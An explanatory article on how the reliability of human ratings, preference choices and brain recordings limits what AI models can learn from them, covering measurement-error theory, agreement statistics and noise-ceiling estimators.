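# How the reliability of human signals limits what AI can learn from them

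## What makes a human signal reliable?

Developers train AI systems partly on signals from people, such as scores for an answer, choices between two answers and, in some research, recordings of brain activity. When the same people respond to the same material again, part of the signal changes. Reliability is a statistical measure of how much stays the same. It runs from 0, for scores that vary only by chance, to 1, for scores free of random error. Psychologists developed the theory for mental tests in the early twentieth century. AI researchers now apply it to training data because even a model that had learned people's average judgments perfectly would disagree with any single noisy record of them.

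Suppose five people score one chatbot answer from 1 to 5, giving it 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A week later, the person who gave the 2 scores it again and gives a 4, so the average moves from 3.6 to 4.0. A model trained on these scores could learn to predict the average, each person's own score, or whatever would stay consistent if all five repeated the task many times. The sensible target depends on why the scores differ. Five people may want different things from an answer, but someone who moves from 2 to 4 in a week probably made a mistake or never had a firm view.

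Real data contain larger swings. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same exchange (a user's "Hello" and a one-line greeting in return) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose this example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* because it was extreme. They also examined 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items, each pair scored by a single annotator. In 136 of those pairs, about one in five, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

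### How the signals enter training

Most training on human judgments uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Annotators take part only in the first step, so any error in their choices reaches the language model through the reward model.

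Annotators can also rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information, though they can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Comparisons are often graded too. A five-point form runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point form leaves out the tie, so annotators must favor one answer. Developers then usually keep only the winner, which loses a clue to how repeatable the choice was.

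To get from choices to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. For each recorded choice, training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

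The model therefore includes random variation. If A scores one point higher than B, annotators who behave exactly as the equation describes will still choose B 27% of the time. The assumption that each answer has one stable score is harder to defend. Lambert objects in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent circular preferences.

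Brain recordings are another kind of human signal. Volunteers listen to a story or look at pictures while a scanner measures their brain activity, and researchers fit an encoding model, usually a linear map from an AI model's internal features to the measured responses. Fitting the encoding model leaves the AI model unchanged, but in brain-tuning, researchers also change the AI model so that it predicts the recordings better. A volunteer who hears the same story twice produces two different recordings, so reliability matters here too. Moments of the story take the place of answers, and repeated listening takes the place of repeated rating.

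### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T is the true score, the average that an item would receive over endless repetitions of the same measurement, and E is the error, whatever is left over. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and that they have no correlation with true scores or with the errors of other measurements. Under those assumptions the variances add, and reliability, written ρ, is the share of observed variance that belongs to true scores:

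ρ = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Nobody can observe the true score T, but two measurements of the same items are enough to estimate the reliability ρ, the share of variance in observed scores X that comes from T. If both measurements have the same true scores and equally large, independent errors, their covariance is Var(T). Dividing by Var(X) gives their correlation, which is ρ. A correlation of 0.5 between two interchangeable raters therefore means that half the variance in each rater's scores is error. Observed scores correlate with true scores at √ρ, so even a model that predicted every true score exactly would correlate at only 0.71 with either rater, which is the simplest example of a noise ceiling.

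A true score in this sense is an average, and it need not be anybody's opinion. The annotator who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 has an average of about 53 so far, but Ghafouri and colleagues class the case as a non-attitude, a response from someone with no view to report. More ratings from this annotator would make the average more precise, but it still would not be worth learning. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They object that a model of random choice gives no way to distinguish this person from one who has no preference.

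The assumption that errors cancel can also fail. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. If inconsistency makes people lenient, averaging their ratings will not remove the bias. But the gap could instead come from the scale, because someone who rates most prompts near the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

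### What error does to a correlation

Researchers usually compare a model with people by correlating two sets of scores, and error in either set pulls the correlation towards zero. Take two measurements, X = T_x + E_x and Y = T_y + E_y. The errors are unrelated to everything else, so the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of the true scores. Their standard deviations are larger than those of the true scores, however, because the errors add variance. The standard deviation of T_x is √ρ_x times that of X, and likewise for Y. Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives the attenuation formula:

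r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction for unreliable measurement in 1904. If two quantities truly correlate at 0.8 and researchers measure each with a reliability of 0.5, they will observe a correlation of 0.4. A model that always gives the same answer the same score has no random error of its own, so when researchers compare its scores with people's, only the human error lowers the correlation. With a human reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.57.

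The statistician Udny Yule pointed out in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, that increasing the number of observations alone does not reduce the gap between the observed and the true correlation. A hundred thousand answers with one noisy rating each give a very precise estimate of the attenuated correlation. To close the gap, researchers have to measure the same items again, or estimate the reliability and divide the observed correlation by its square root. Underestimating the reliability inflates the corrected correlation, sometimes above 1.

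### Averaging over raters

Averaging k ratings of an item leaves the true score alone and, if the errors are independent, divides the error variance by k. Putting Var(E)/k in place of Var(E) in the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, three raters give 1.5/2 = 0.75, and five give 2.5/3 = 0.83. Reaching 0.90 takes nine raters, and reaching 0.95 takes nineteen. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore takes ten additional raters, two more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90.

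Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs for which 13 people had each rated how similar the two words are. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the mean of all 13 had 0.950. They then collected the whole dataset twice more, with 13 new ratings per pair each time. Comparing the two new collections gave a reliability of 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13. The formula's predictions, computed from only two ratings per pair, closely followed the measured curve. Wong and Paritosh complain that many papers on language data report the reliability of one rater while using the average of several, and so understate the quality of their data. They recommend reporting both numbers, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the other describes the data that people use. The formula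 applies to means, and they knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

Independence is the condition that real projects break most easily. SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting mistakes and some from deferring to their colleagues. In either case, the errors in the second round are no longer independent, so a Spearman–Brown reliability estimate computed from those ratings is likely to be too high.

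### Measures of agreement

For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", the simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of items to which two people give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone when one label is rare. If two raters each mark 5% of answers as harmful at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if the two raters labelled independently at their own usual rates, a quantity that *Beyond kappa* defines by multiplying the raters' separate rates for each label and adding up the products:

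κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The random raters above get a kappa of 0. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners gave a yes-or-no rating to each of 60 eyes and agreed on 53, nearly all of them "yes". For comparison, the paper also rebalances the data by hand while keeping the number of agreements fixed.

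| Ratings | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | about 86% | 0.18 |
| Rebalanced | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | about 50% | 0.77 |

Statisticians disagree about how to read the first row. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that examiners may say "yes" often because most eyes warrant a "yes", and that kappa gives them no credit for getting this right. The objection is fair, but the original data contain only one agreed "no", so there is almost no evidence that the examiners can recognize a "no". Recognizing the rare label is usually the point of a safety dataset. Publishing the counts beside both figures lets readers see this problem.

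Fleiss' kappa extends the correction to more than two raters, but it too can be low when agreement is high. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes this as a paradox of all kappa-like measures. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing and, on ordered scales, can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

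The usual reliability measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its basic form, it treats raters as interchangeable and estimates the share of variance that lies between items, which is the ρ of classical test theory. An ordinary correlation can be misleading because it can be high even when the scores disagree. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability* gives an example in which two rounds of measurement correlate at 0.98 although the second set of values is nowhere near the first. Similarly, if one rater scores every answer exactly two points above another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. The basic ICC counts this offset as error. The offset matters if a model learns the scores themselves, but not if each rater's scores are used only to rank answers against one another, since it doesn't change the ranking.

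All these coefficients usually compare different people, whereas test–retest reliability compares the same person's answers at different times. Only such repetition can separate error from stable disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which participants chose between two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the choices without seeing their earlier ones. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which choices are least predictable when the two answers are close in quality. But the "slightly better" group had only 29 comparisons, so its true rate could be 50%, the rate expected by chance, or as high as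 the other group's.

### Why the range of items matters

The reliability of a questionnaire or a group of raters depends on which items they measure, because Var(T) does, though people often speak of reliability as a fixed property. Suppose the error variance is 1. If the answers range from dreadful to excellent, with a true variance of 4, reliability is 4/5 = 0.80. If the answers are all fairly good, with a true variance of 1, the same raters making errors of the same size have a reliability of 1/2 = 0.50. *Superior reproducibility and repeatability in automated quantitative pupillometry* distinguishes reliability, which depends on how varied the measured population is, from agreement, which is how close repeated measurements lie on the original scale and does not depend on the population.

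In AI training, the two answers that annotators compare tend to become closer in quality as models improve, since both are then competent. Lambert shows two replies from test versions of ChatGPT so similar in content that a choice between them can carry little information. A reliability figure from an older dataset with weaker models may therefore overstate the reliability of a new one, even if the same annotators follow the same instructions.

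### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats. Validity is the degree to which it captures the thing it is meant to capture.

SummEval's coherence ratings show that two groups of raters can each be reliable and still disagree. Narayanan puts the reliability of the experts' average at 0.79 and that of the crowdworkers' average at 0.83, yet the two averages correlate at only 0.04. A 32-billion-parameter language model that scored the same summaries correlated at 0.57 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers, or about 0.64 and 0.03 after correction for attenuation. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since any one worker's ratings correlated at about 0.63 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did separate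 the systems.

Narayanan does not identify the cause, and the two panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, so we cannot conclude from the data that the experts were right. But collecting more of the same ratings would not resolve the disagreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average rating of fifty such crowdworkers would have a reliability of 0.98 and still correlate with the experts' average at about 0.04.

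## How is a noise ceiling estimated?

A model that correlates at 0.60 with people's ratings may be almost perfect or mediocre, depending on how noisy the ratings are. To tell which, researchers need the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get against those noisy ratings. In the example above, a reliability of 0.5 put the ceiling at 0.71. With real data, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from repeated measurements, and the common methods can produce quite different estimates.

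### Origins in sensory neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into the problem when they began modeling how single neurons respond to natural sounds and images. Earlier experiments had used a few simple stimuli, such as pure tones, and repeated each one so often that averaging removed most of the noise. Natural stimuli vary in too many ways for that. Sampling ten dimensions even sparsely takes about 2^10, or 1,024, stimuli, which leaves time for only a few repetitions of each. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 could then come from either an excellent model of noisy recordings or a rather poor model of clean ones.

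In 2002, Sahani and Linden divided the variance of a neuron's recorded response into signal power, which depends on the stimulus, and noise power, which doesn't. They scored models by the share of signal power explained. A perfect model scores 100%, but scores have no lower limit. If a model's predictions are unrelated to the response, its score is minus the variance of the predictions divided by the signal power, so random predictions score worse the more they vary. Schoppe and colleagues added noise to a neural network's predictions until the score fell to −39%. The predictions still followed some of the main peaks in the neuron's firing, but a model that always predicted 800 spikes per second would have scored higher, at zero.

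Hsu and colleagues proposed another measure in 2004, the model's correlation divided by the highest correlation that the noise allows. It stays between −1 and 1 in practice, and values near zero simply mean that the model predicts nothing. Hsu and colleagues estimated the maximum by comparing one half of the recordings with the other half. Schoppe and colleagues replaced this laborious step with a direct calculation from the signal variance:

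r_normalized = Cov(ŷ, ȳ) / √(Var(signal) × Var(ŷ))

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the recorded response averaged over repetitions. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, a 2025 study of neurons in the auditory system, uses the same formula. When the response to a sound was recorded only once, signal can't be separated from noise, so the study sets the normalized correlation equal to the raw one, which counts all of the noise against the model.

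### The highest correlation a model can reach

The ceiling follows from a short argument, which *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) sets out in full. Let Y be the recorded score of an item and s its true score. A model f gives each item one fixed prediction, and random error in Y has no correlation with a fixed prediction, so the covariance of f with Y equals its covariance with s. No covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

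Corr(f, Y) = Cov(f, s) / (SD(f) × SD(Y)) ≤ SD(s) / SD(Y) = √ρ

A model reaches this bound if its predictions equal the true scores. It also reaches the bound if its predictions are all one point too low, or twice as spread out as the true scores, because shifting or rescaling predictions does not change a correlation.

Neuroscientists call each presentation of a stimulus a trial. If the signal variance is σ_s² and the noise variance of one trial is σ_η², an average of n trials has a noise variance of σ_η²/n, provided the errors are independent. The ceiling for a model that predicts the average is

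ceiling for an average = √( σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n) )

This is the square root of the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for n measurements. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the ceilings are as follows.

| Trials per item | Ceiling for predicting the average | Ceiling for predicting one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
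| 64 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The last column stays the same because each trial contains the full noise variance of 4, however many other trials exist. Extra trials make the estimate of the single-trial ceiling more precise, but they don't raise the ceiling. A ceiling therefore has to match the way researchers computed the score. A correlation of 0.40 is 89% of the ceiling if the model predicted single trials and 41% if it predicted averages of 64 trials.

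In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, researchers fit an encoding model to one part of the recordings and test it on another. Both parts contain noise. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, call the usual bound a "test-data noise ceiling" because it reflects only the noise in the test recordings and assumes unlimited training data. An encoding model with exactly the right features can still fall short of this ceiling if researchers had too little data to fit the weights, so a gap doesn't prove that the features are wrong. A stricter definition would account for the size of the training set and the fitting method, but nobody had proposed one when they wrote.

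### Estimating the ceiling for an average

In the split-half method, researchers randomly divide each item's trials into two equal groups, average each group and correlate the two sets of averages across items. The result, r_half, is the reliability of an average of n/2 trials. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full average, and the square root turns that into a ceiling:

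ceiling = √( 2r_half / (1 + r_half) )

A single split can give an estimate that is too high or too low by chance, so researchers repeat the procedure with many random splits. *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed*, a simulation study, found that combining many splits gave much more accurate reliabilities for reaction-time tasks than the common shortcut of averaging sets of trials and computing Cronbach's alpha, another reliability coefficient.

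The estimated ceiling depends on whether one averages across splits before or after taking the square root. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the square root for each split and then averages. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) advises averaging the corrected reliabilities first, to avoid an extra bias. If two splits gave reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, averaging first would put the ceiling at 0.71 and averaging second would put it at 0.67. Splits differ this much only when data are scarce. The method fails when the two halves correlate near or below zero, in which case Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero. As a rough guide to how much data is enough, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* mentions a laboratory that routinely used the method on hundreds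 of images with about 50 trials each.

The across-trial variance method estimates noise without splitting the data. Researchers compute the variance of the responses to each item across trials, then average over items to get the noise variance, σ_η². Next, they average the responses to each item and compute the variance of these averages across items. This variance includes both the signal and the noise that remains after averaging over n trials, so subtracting σ_η²/n leaves the signal variance. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a 2026 fMRI study, estimates noise this way from three responses to each image.

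For example, suppose responses to the same image have a variance of 1.5 across three trials, and the averaged responses have a variance of 2.0 across images. Averaging leaves a noise variance of 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the signal variance is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the ceiling is √(1.5/2.0) = 0.87. Maier and colleagues warn that the variance across trials should be calculated by dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of trials. Dividing by n instead would lower the estimated trial variance from 1.5 to 1.0 and raise the ceiling to 0.91. The error is largest for datasets with few repetitions.

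### The missing square root

In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) point out that split-half reliability is the largest share of variance that a perfect model could explain. Because it is a correlation, researchers easily mistake it for the highest correlation that a model could reach. This mistaken reading was the most common one in their analysis of the literature.

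If the two halves of a dataset correlate at 0.50, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.67 for the full average. The noise ceiling, or highest possible correlation, is then √0.67 = 0.82. A model that correlates at 0.60 has reached 73% of the ceiling. Dividing by the reliability of 0.67 instead of its square root would wrongly give 90%.

The model explains 0.60² = 36% of the total variance, and a perfect model would explain 67%, so this model explains 54% of the explainable variance. Both 73% and 54% are correct, but the first is a ratio of correlations and the second is a ratio of variances, so papers need to state which they report. Researchers who score their models by explained variance (R²) should divide by the reliability itself, without taking its square root.

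Omitting the square root from a correlation ceiling multiplies the normalized score by 1/√ρ, where ρ is the reliability. That adds about 5% to the score when ρ is 0.90 but more than doubles it when ρ is 0.20. The mistake inflates scores most on the noisiest data, so it can reverse a comparison between a clean dataset and a noisy one.

### Ceilings for single recordings

Many experiments play a long story or film to each person only once, so researchers use other people's recordings in place of repeated trials. Averaging recordings across people is risky, particularly in brain areas that process language, because matching locations in two brains may respond to different things. Instead, researchers often fit a separate encoding model to each person and score it on that person's own recording, so they need the single-trial ceiling.

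The simplest estimator is the leave-one-out correlation, which correlates one person's recording with the average of everyone else's. The average stands in for a perfect prediction, but it contains noise too, so the estimate is too low. If everyone has the same signal and the same amount of noise, the estimate equals the true single-trial ceiling multiplied by the ceiling for an average of the other n − 1 recordings. With five people and the variances in the table above, the estimate is 0.45 × 0.71 = 0.32.

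The trial-to-mean correlation differs only in that the average includes the person being tested. Some of that person's noise is therefore on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation to 0.60 in the same example. Even recordings of pure noise would correlate with their own average at 1/√n for n people, which is 0.25 for 16. Both estimates approach the true ceiling of 0.45 as n grows, and with 41 people they are 0.43 and 0.47.

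Researchers often report these two figures as the lower and upper bounds of the ceiling. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* does this in its analysis of how much each person's brain responses differ between pairs of stimuli. In that kind of analysis, a model makes the same prediction for everyone, but the two bounds become unreliable when a model makes a separate prediction for each person.

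A third method, leave-one-out prediction, imitates the fitting of an encoding model. Researchers train a linear model to predict one person's recording from all the other people's recordings and test it on time points that they held back. They repeat this with different numbers of people and fit a curve of the form

estimate(n) = ceiling × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where τ sets how fast the estimate levels off. The fitted curve gives a ceiling for an unlimited number of people. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2021 for comparing language models with brain recordings, and many later studies of language adopted it.

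### When the signal differs between people

The calculations so far assume that every trial carries the same signal and only the noise changes. Maier and colleagues worked out what happens to all five estimators when this is false. They describe the recording from one voxel or electrode on one trial as

recording = constant + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K + noise

Each φ is a pattern over time that the stimulus evokes, and each w is how strongly the voxel expresses that pattern on that trial. During a story, one pattern might follow the loudness of the voice and another the arrival of new characters. The patterns are the same for everyone, but the weights may differ from person to person.

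In the homogeneous case, the weights are the same on every trial. Repeating a stimulus to one person under identical conditions comes close to this. In the heterogeneous case, the weights change between trials, as they do when the trials come from different people. They can also change within one person if the electrodes sit slightly differently in a second session or the stimulus has become familiar.

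For averages, both estimators are accurate in the homogeneous case if the recording is long enough (the split-half method also needs equal noise in every trial). In the heterogeneous case, both give estimates that are too low. Responses at a given moment differ partly because of noise and partly because the weights differ, but the across-trial variance method subtracts all of this variation as noise. The differences in weights also lower the split-half correlation. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it becomes negligible with enough trials.

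Adding more people doesn't remove the bias from the leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlations. As n grows, both approach the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine similarity between the person's weights and the average weights. This similarity is 1 if the person mixes the patterns in the same proportions as the group, even if all of that person's responses are stronger, and lower if the proportions differ. For example, if one person's voxel expresses only the first of two patterns and the group average is half of each, the cosine is 0.71, so a true ceiling of 0.60 would appear as 0.42 even with unlimited people. An encoding model fitted to that person could reach 0.50, which is below the true ceiling but 118% of the estimated one.

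Leave-one-out prediction can avoid this problem because the linear model learns how to weight other people's recordings for each target. But it needs far more data. Using 296 voxels from each of 15 other people gives 4,440 predictors, more than twice the number of time points in a 48-minute film scanned every 1.5 seconds. The linear model then fits noise in the training data and predicts worse on new data. The exponential curve doesn't account for this growing error, and it also assumes that the estimate levels off quickly. Both flaws lower the estimated ceiling, and Maier and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason why published encoding models so often score above ceilings estimated by this method.

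They compared the theory with three sets of recordings:

- **THINGS fMRI1:** one person saw 100 images 12 times each, spread over 12 sessions. The analysis used 1,049 voxels in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see.
- **THINGS EEG2:** one person saw 200 images 80 times each while electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity. Each combination of 17 channels and 100 time points counted as a separate unit.
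- **Sherlock:** 16 people each watched the first episode of the television series once in a scanner. The analysis covered 296 voxels in the primary visual cortex and 327 in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognize objects.

For each set of real recordings, they also simulated recordings with similar properties and a known ceiling. The simulations matched the formulas closely. In those modelled on Sherlock, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more people, so it was no longer an upper bound. Leave-one-out prediction did better than leave-one-out correlation in the real Sherlock recordings, but in the simulated ones it levelled off far below the true ceiling.

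The across-trial variance and split-half methods also overestimated the noise ceiling when there were few stimuli and the signal was weak. Random error makes some estimates of the signal variance too large and others negative. Replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average too high.

| Estimator | Ceiling estimated | Same signal in every trial | Signal differs between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
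| Split-half with Spearman–Brown | Average | Accurate with long recordings and equal noise | Too low, but improves with more trials |
| Across-trial variance | Average | Accurate with long recordings | Too low, but improves with more trials |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Single trial | Too low, but improves with more trials | Too low even with unlimited trials |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Single trial | Usually too high, but improves with more trials | Can be too low, so not an upper bound |
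| Leave-one-out prediction | Single trial | Too low in practice | Too low in practice |

The simulations come from the same family of models as the formulas, so their agreement tests the mathematics more than it tests whether the models describe the brain. The real recordings cannot determine the true ceiling either, because many combinations of signal, noise and differing weights produce the same curves with different ceilings. For averages, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

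Because of that uncertainty, Maier and colleagues' main recommendation is to report an interval when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. The interval's lower end is the raw score, which would be right if the ceiling were 1. Its upper end is the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 and a lower bound of 0.50 would get an interval from 0.30 to 0.60. If the lower bound were 0.25, the interval would run from 0.30 to 1, and the model could be anywhere from poor to perfect.

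For averages, they recommend the across-trial variance method in both cases. For single trials from different people, they suggest taking the highest of several lower bounds for each voxel, but using separate data to choose which one. Otherwise researchers would pick whichever estimate was highest by chance.

### Noise that trials share

All five estimators treat whatever repeats as signal, so noise that also repeats makes the ceiling too high. This happens, for example, when a scanner drifts in the same way during every run.

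Suppose an average has a signal variance of 1, independent noise of 0.5 and shared noise of 0.5. The shared noise appears in both halves of any split, so the reliability seems to be 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the ceiling 0.87. A perfect model of the signal would reach only √(1/2) = 0.71, or 82% of the estimated ceiling, and its developers would keep looking for improvements that don't exist. Adding trials doesn't close this gap. As the independent noise disappears, the estimated ceiling approaches 1, but the highest correlation a model can reach approaches only 0.82, so a perfect model still appears to fall 18% short.

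Filtering out slow changes removes much of this drift. But some filters also spread information between neighbouring time points, so Maier and colleagues recommend filtering the training and test data separately and leaving a gap in time between them.

If a frightening scene raises everyone's heart rate, the scan will show the effect each time, and a model that knows the film could predict it. Maier and colleagues count such bodily responses as signal rather than noise. This suits researchers who want to predict recordings, but those who want to know whether a model resembles the brain might count only the patterns that most people share, which would lower the true ceiling.

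Ratings can share noise too. The SummEval experts who saw one another's first-round scores may have copied some of the mistakes in them, and a ceiling computed from their second-round scores would count those mistakes as signal.

### Ceilings for ratings

The same calculations work for ratings, with items in place of stimuli and raters in place of trials. (Choices between two answers need an accuracy ceiling, which is calculated from how often people repeat their choices.) Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used the split-half method on 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They divided the raters into groups of 12 and 13, repeated this 20 times, applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the average correlation between the groups, and took the square root. Several image models reached about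 80% of the ceiling.

They also computed a second ceiling that allows for randomness in the models. Training the same model from a different random starting point changes its predictions, so they trained each model ten times and used the average correlation between runs as its reliability. The adjusted ceiling is the square root of the product of human and model reliability. If human reliability were 0.90 and model reliability 0.80, the ceiling would be 0.85, compared with 0.95 from human reliability alone. The lower figure is useful for judging a single training run, but it isn't a limit on what models can do, because developers can average several runs, and combining models did improve the predictions in this study.

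Reaching a high share of the ceiling also does not show what a model has learned. In the study, the VGG family of models predicted people's authenticity ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which is partly correlated with those ratings.

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller example. In this system, four language models rate how strongly a property applies to a word, from 0 to 6, and the average becomes the word's score. To test it, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 ratings from 921 people on 323 pairs of a word and a property. People rated each pair without a sentence, in a sentence meant to weaken the property, and in one meant to strengthen it. For "bus" and motion, the sentences described a bus parked at the station and a bus speeding down the highway.

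| Condition | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of eight raters | Ceiling | SCRIBE's correlation | Share of ceiling | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% | 14 |
| Weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% | 25 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% | 29 |

The reliabilities are intraclass correlations, and the ceiling is the square root of the reliability for eight raters. Kolling and colleagues checked the ceilings with the split-half method, which gave values within 0.005 of the originals. They also estimated how many other raters, averaged together, would agree with the eight-rater average about as well as SCRIBE did. The number was 2.6 for words without a sentence and 5.1 for words in the weakening sentences, where single raters agreed less with one another. Earlier human ratings of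 the same words without a sentence, from a separate project, reached 84% of the ceiling, slightly more than SCRIBE's 80%.

SCRIBE's scores were about one point lower than people's in two of the three conditions. These percentages don't reflect that difference because such an offset does not affect a correlation. It does increase the mean squared error, for which noise sets a floor instead of a ceiling. In the condition without a sentence, a perfect model would have had an error of 0.36 against the average of eight raters. SCRIBE's error was 2.59, and the offset accounted for 42% of it.

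The last column of the table shows that the number of extra raters needed for reliable ratings depends on the task. Without a sentence, six more raters per item would raise reliability from 0.84 to 0.90 and the ceiling from 0.92 to 0.95. For strengthening sentences, reaching the same reliability would take 21 more. The extra ratings would hardly change SCRIBE's share of the ceiling, though. When Kolling and colleagues used all the ratings they had, about 12 per item, the raw correlations rose to 0.75, 0.73 and 0.67, but the ceilings rose too, and SCRIBE's share stayed at 80%, 80% and 75%.

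## How consistent are human preferences, and what accuracy ceiling follows?

Preference data mostly consist of choices between two answers, so researchers usually score a reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of recorded choices that it predicts correctly. Because people's choices vary, accuracy also has a noise ceiling. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. If annotators agree with each other on only 63% of pairs, a model that always predicts the more popular answer will match a given annotator on more than 63%.

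### From agreement to a ceiling

Take one pair of answers, and suppose that a fraction q of all annotators would choose the more popular one, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. Two annotators picked at random agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A model that doesn't know which annotator it is predicting does best by always picking the popular answer. It is then right with probability q, the share of annotators who choose that answer. If q is 0.8, two annotators agree 68% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time. The model's accuracy is never lower than the rate at which two annotators agree, which is q × q + (1 − q) × (1 − q). Since 1 − q is no larger than q, that rate is no larger than q × q + (1 − q) × q, which equals q.

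If q were the same for every pair in a dataset, we could calculate it from the agreement rate a. Solving the equation above gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which is 75.5% when a is 63%.

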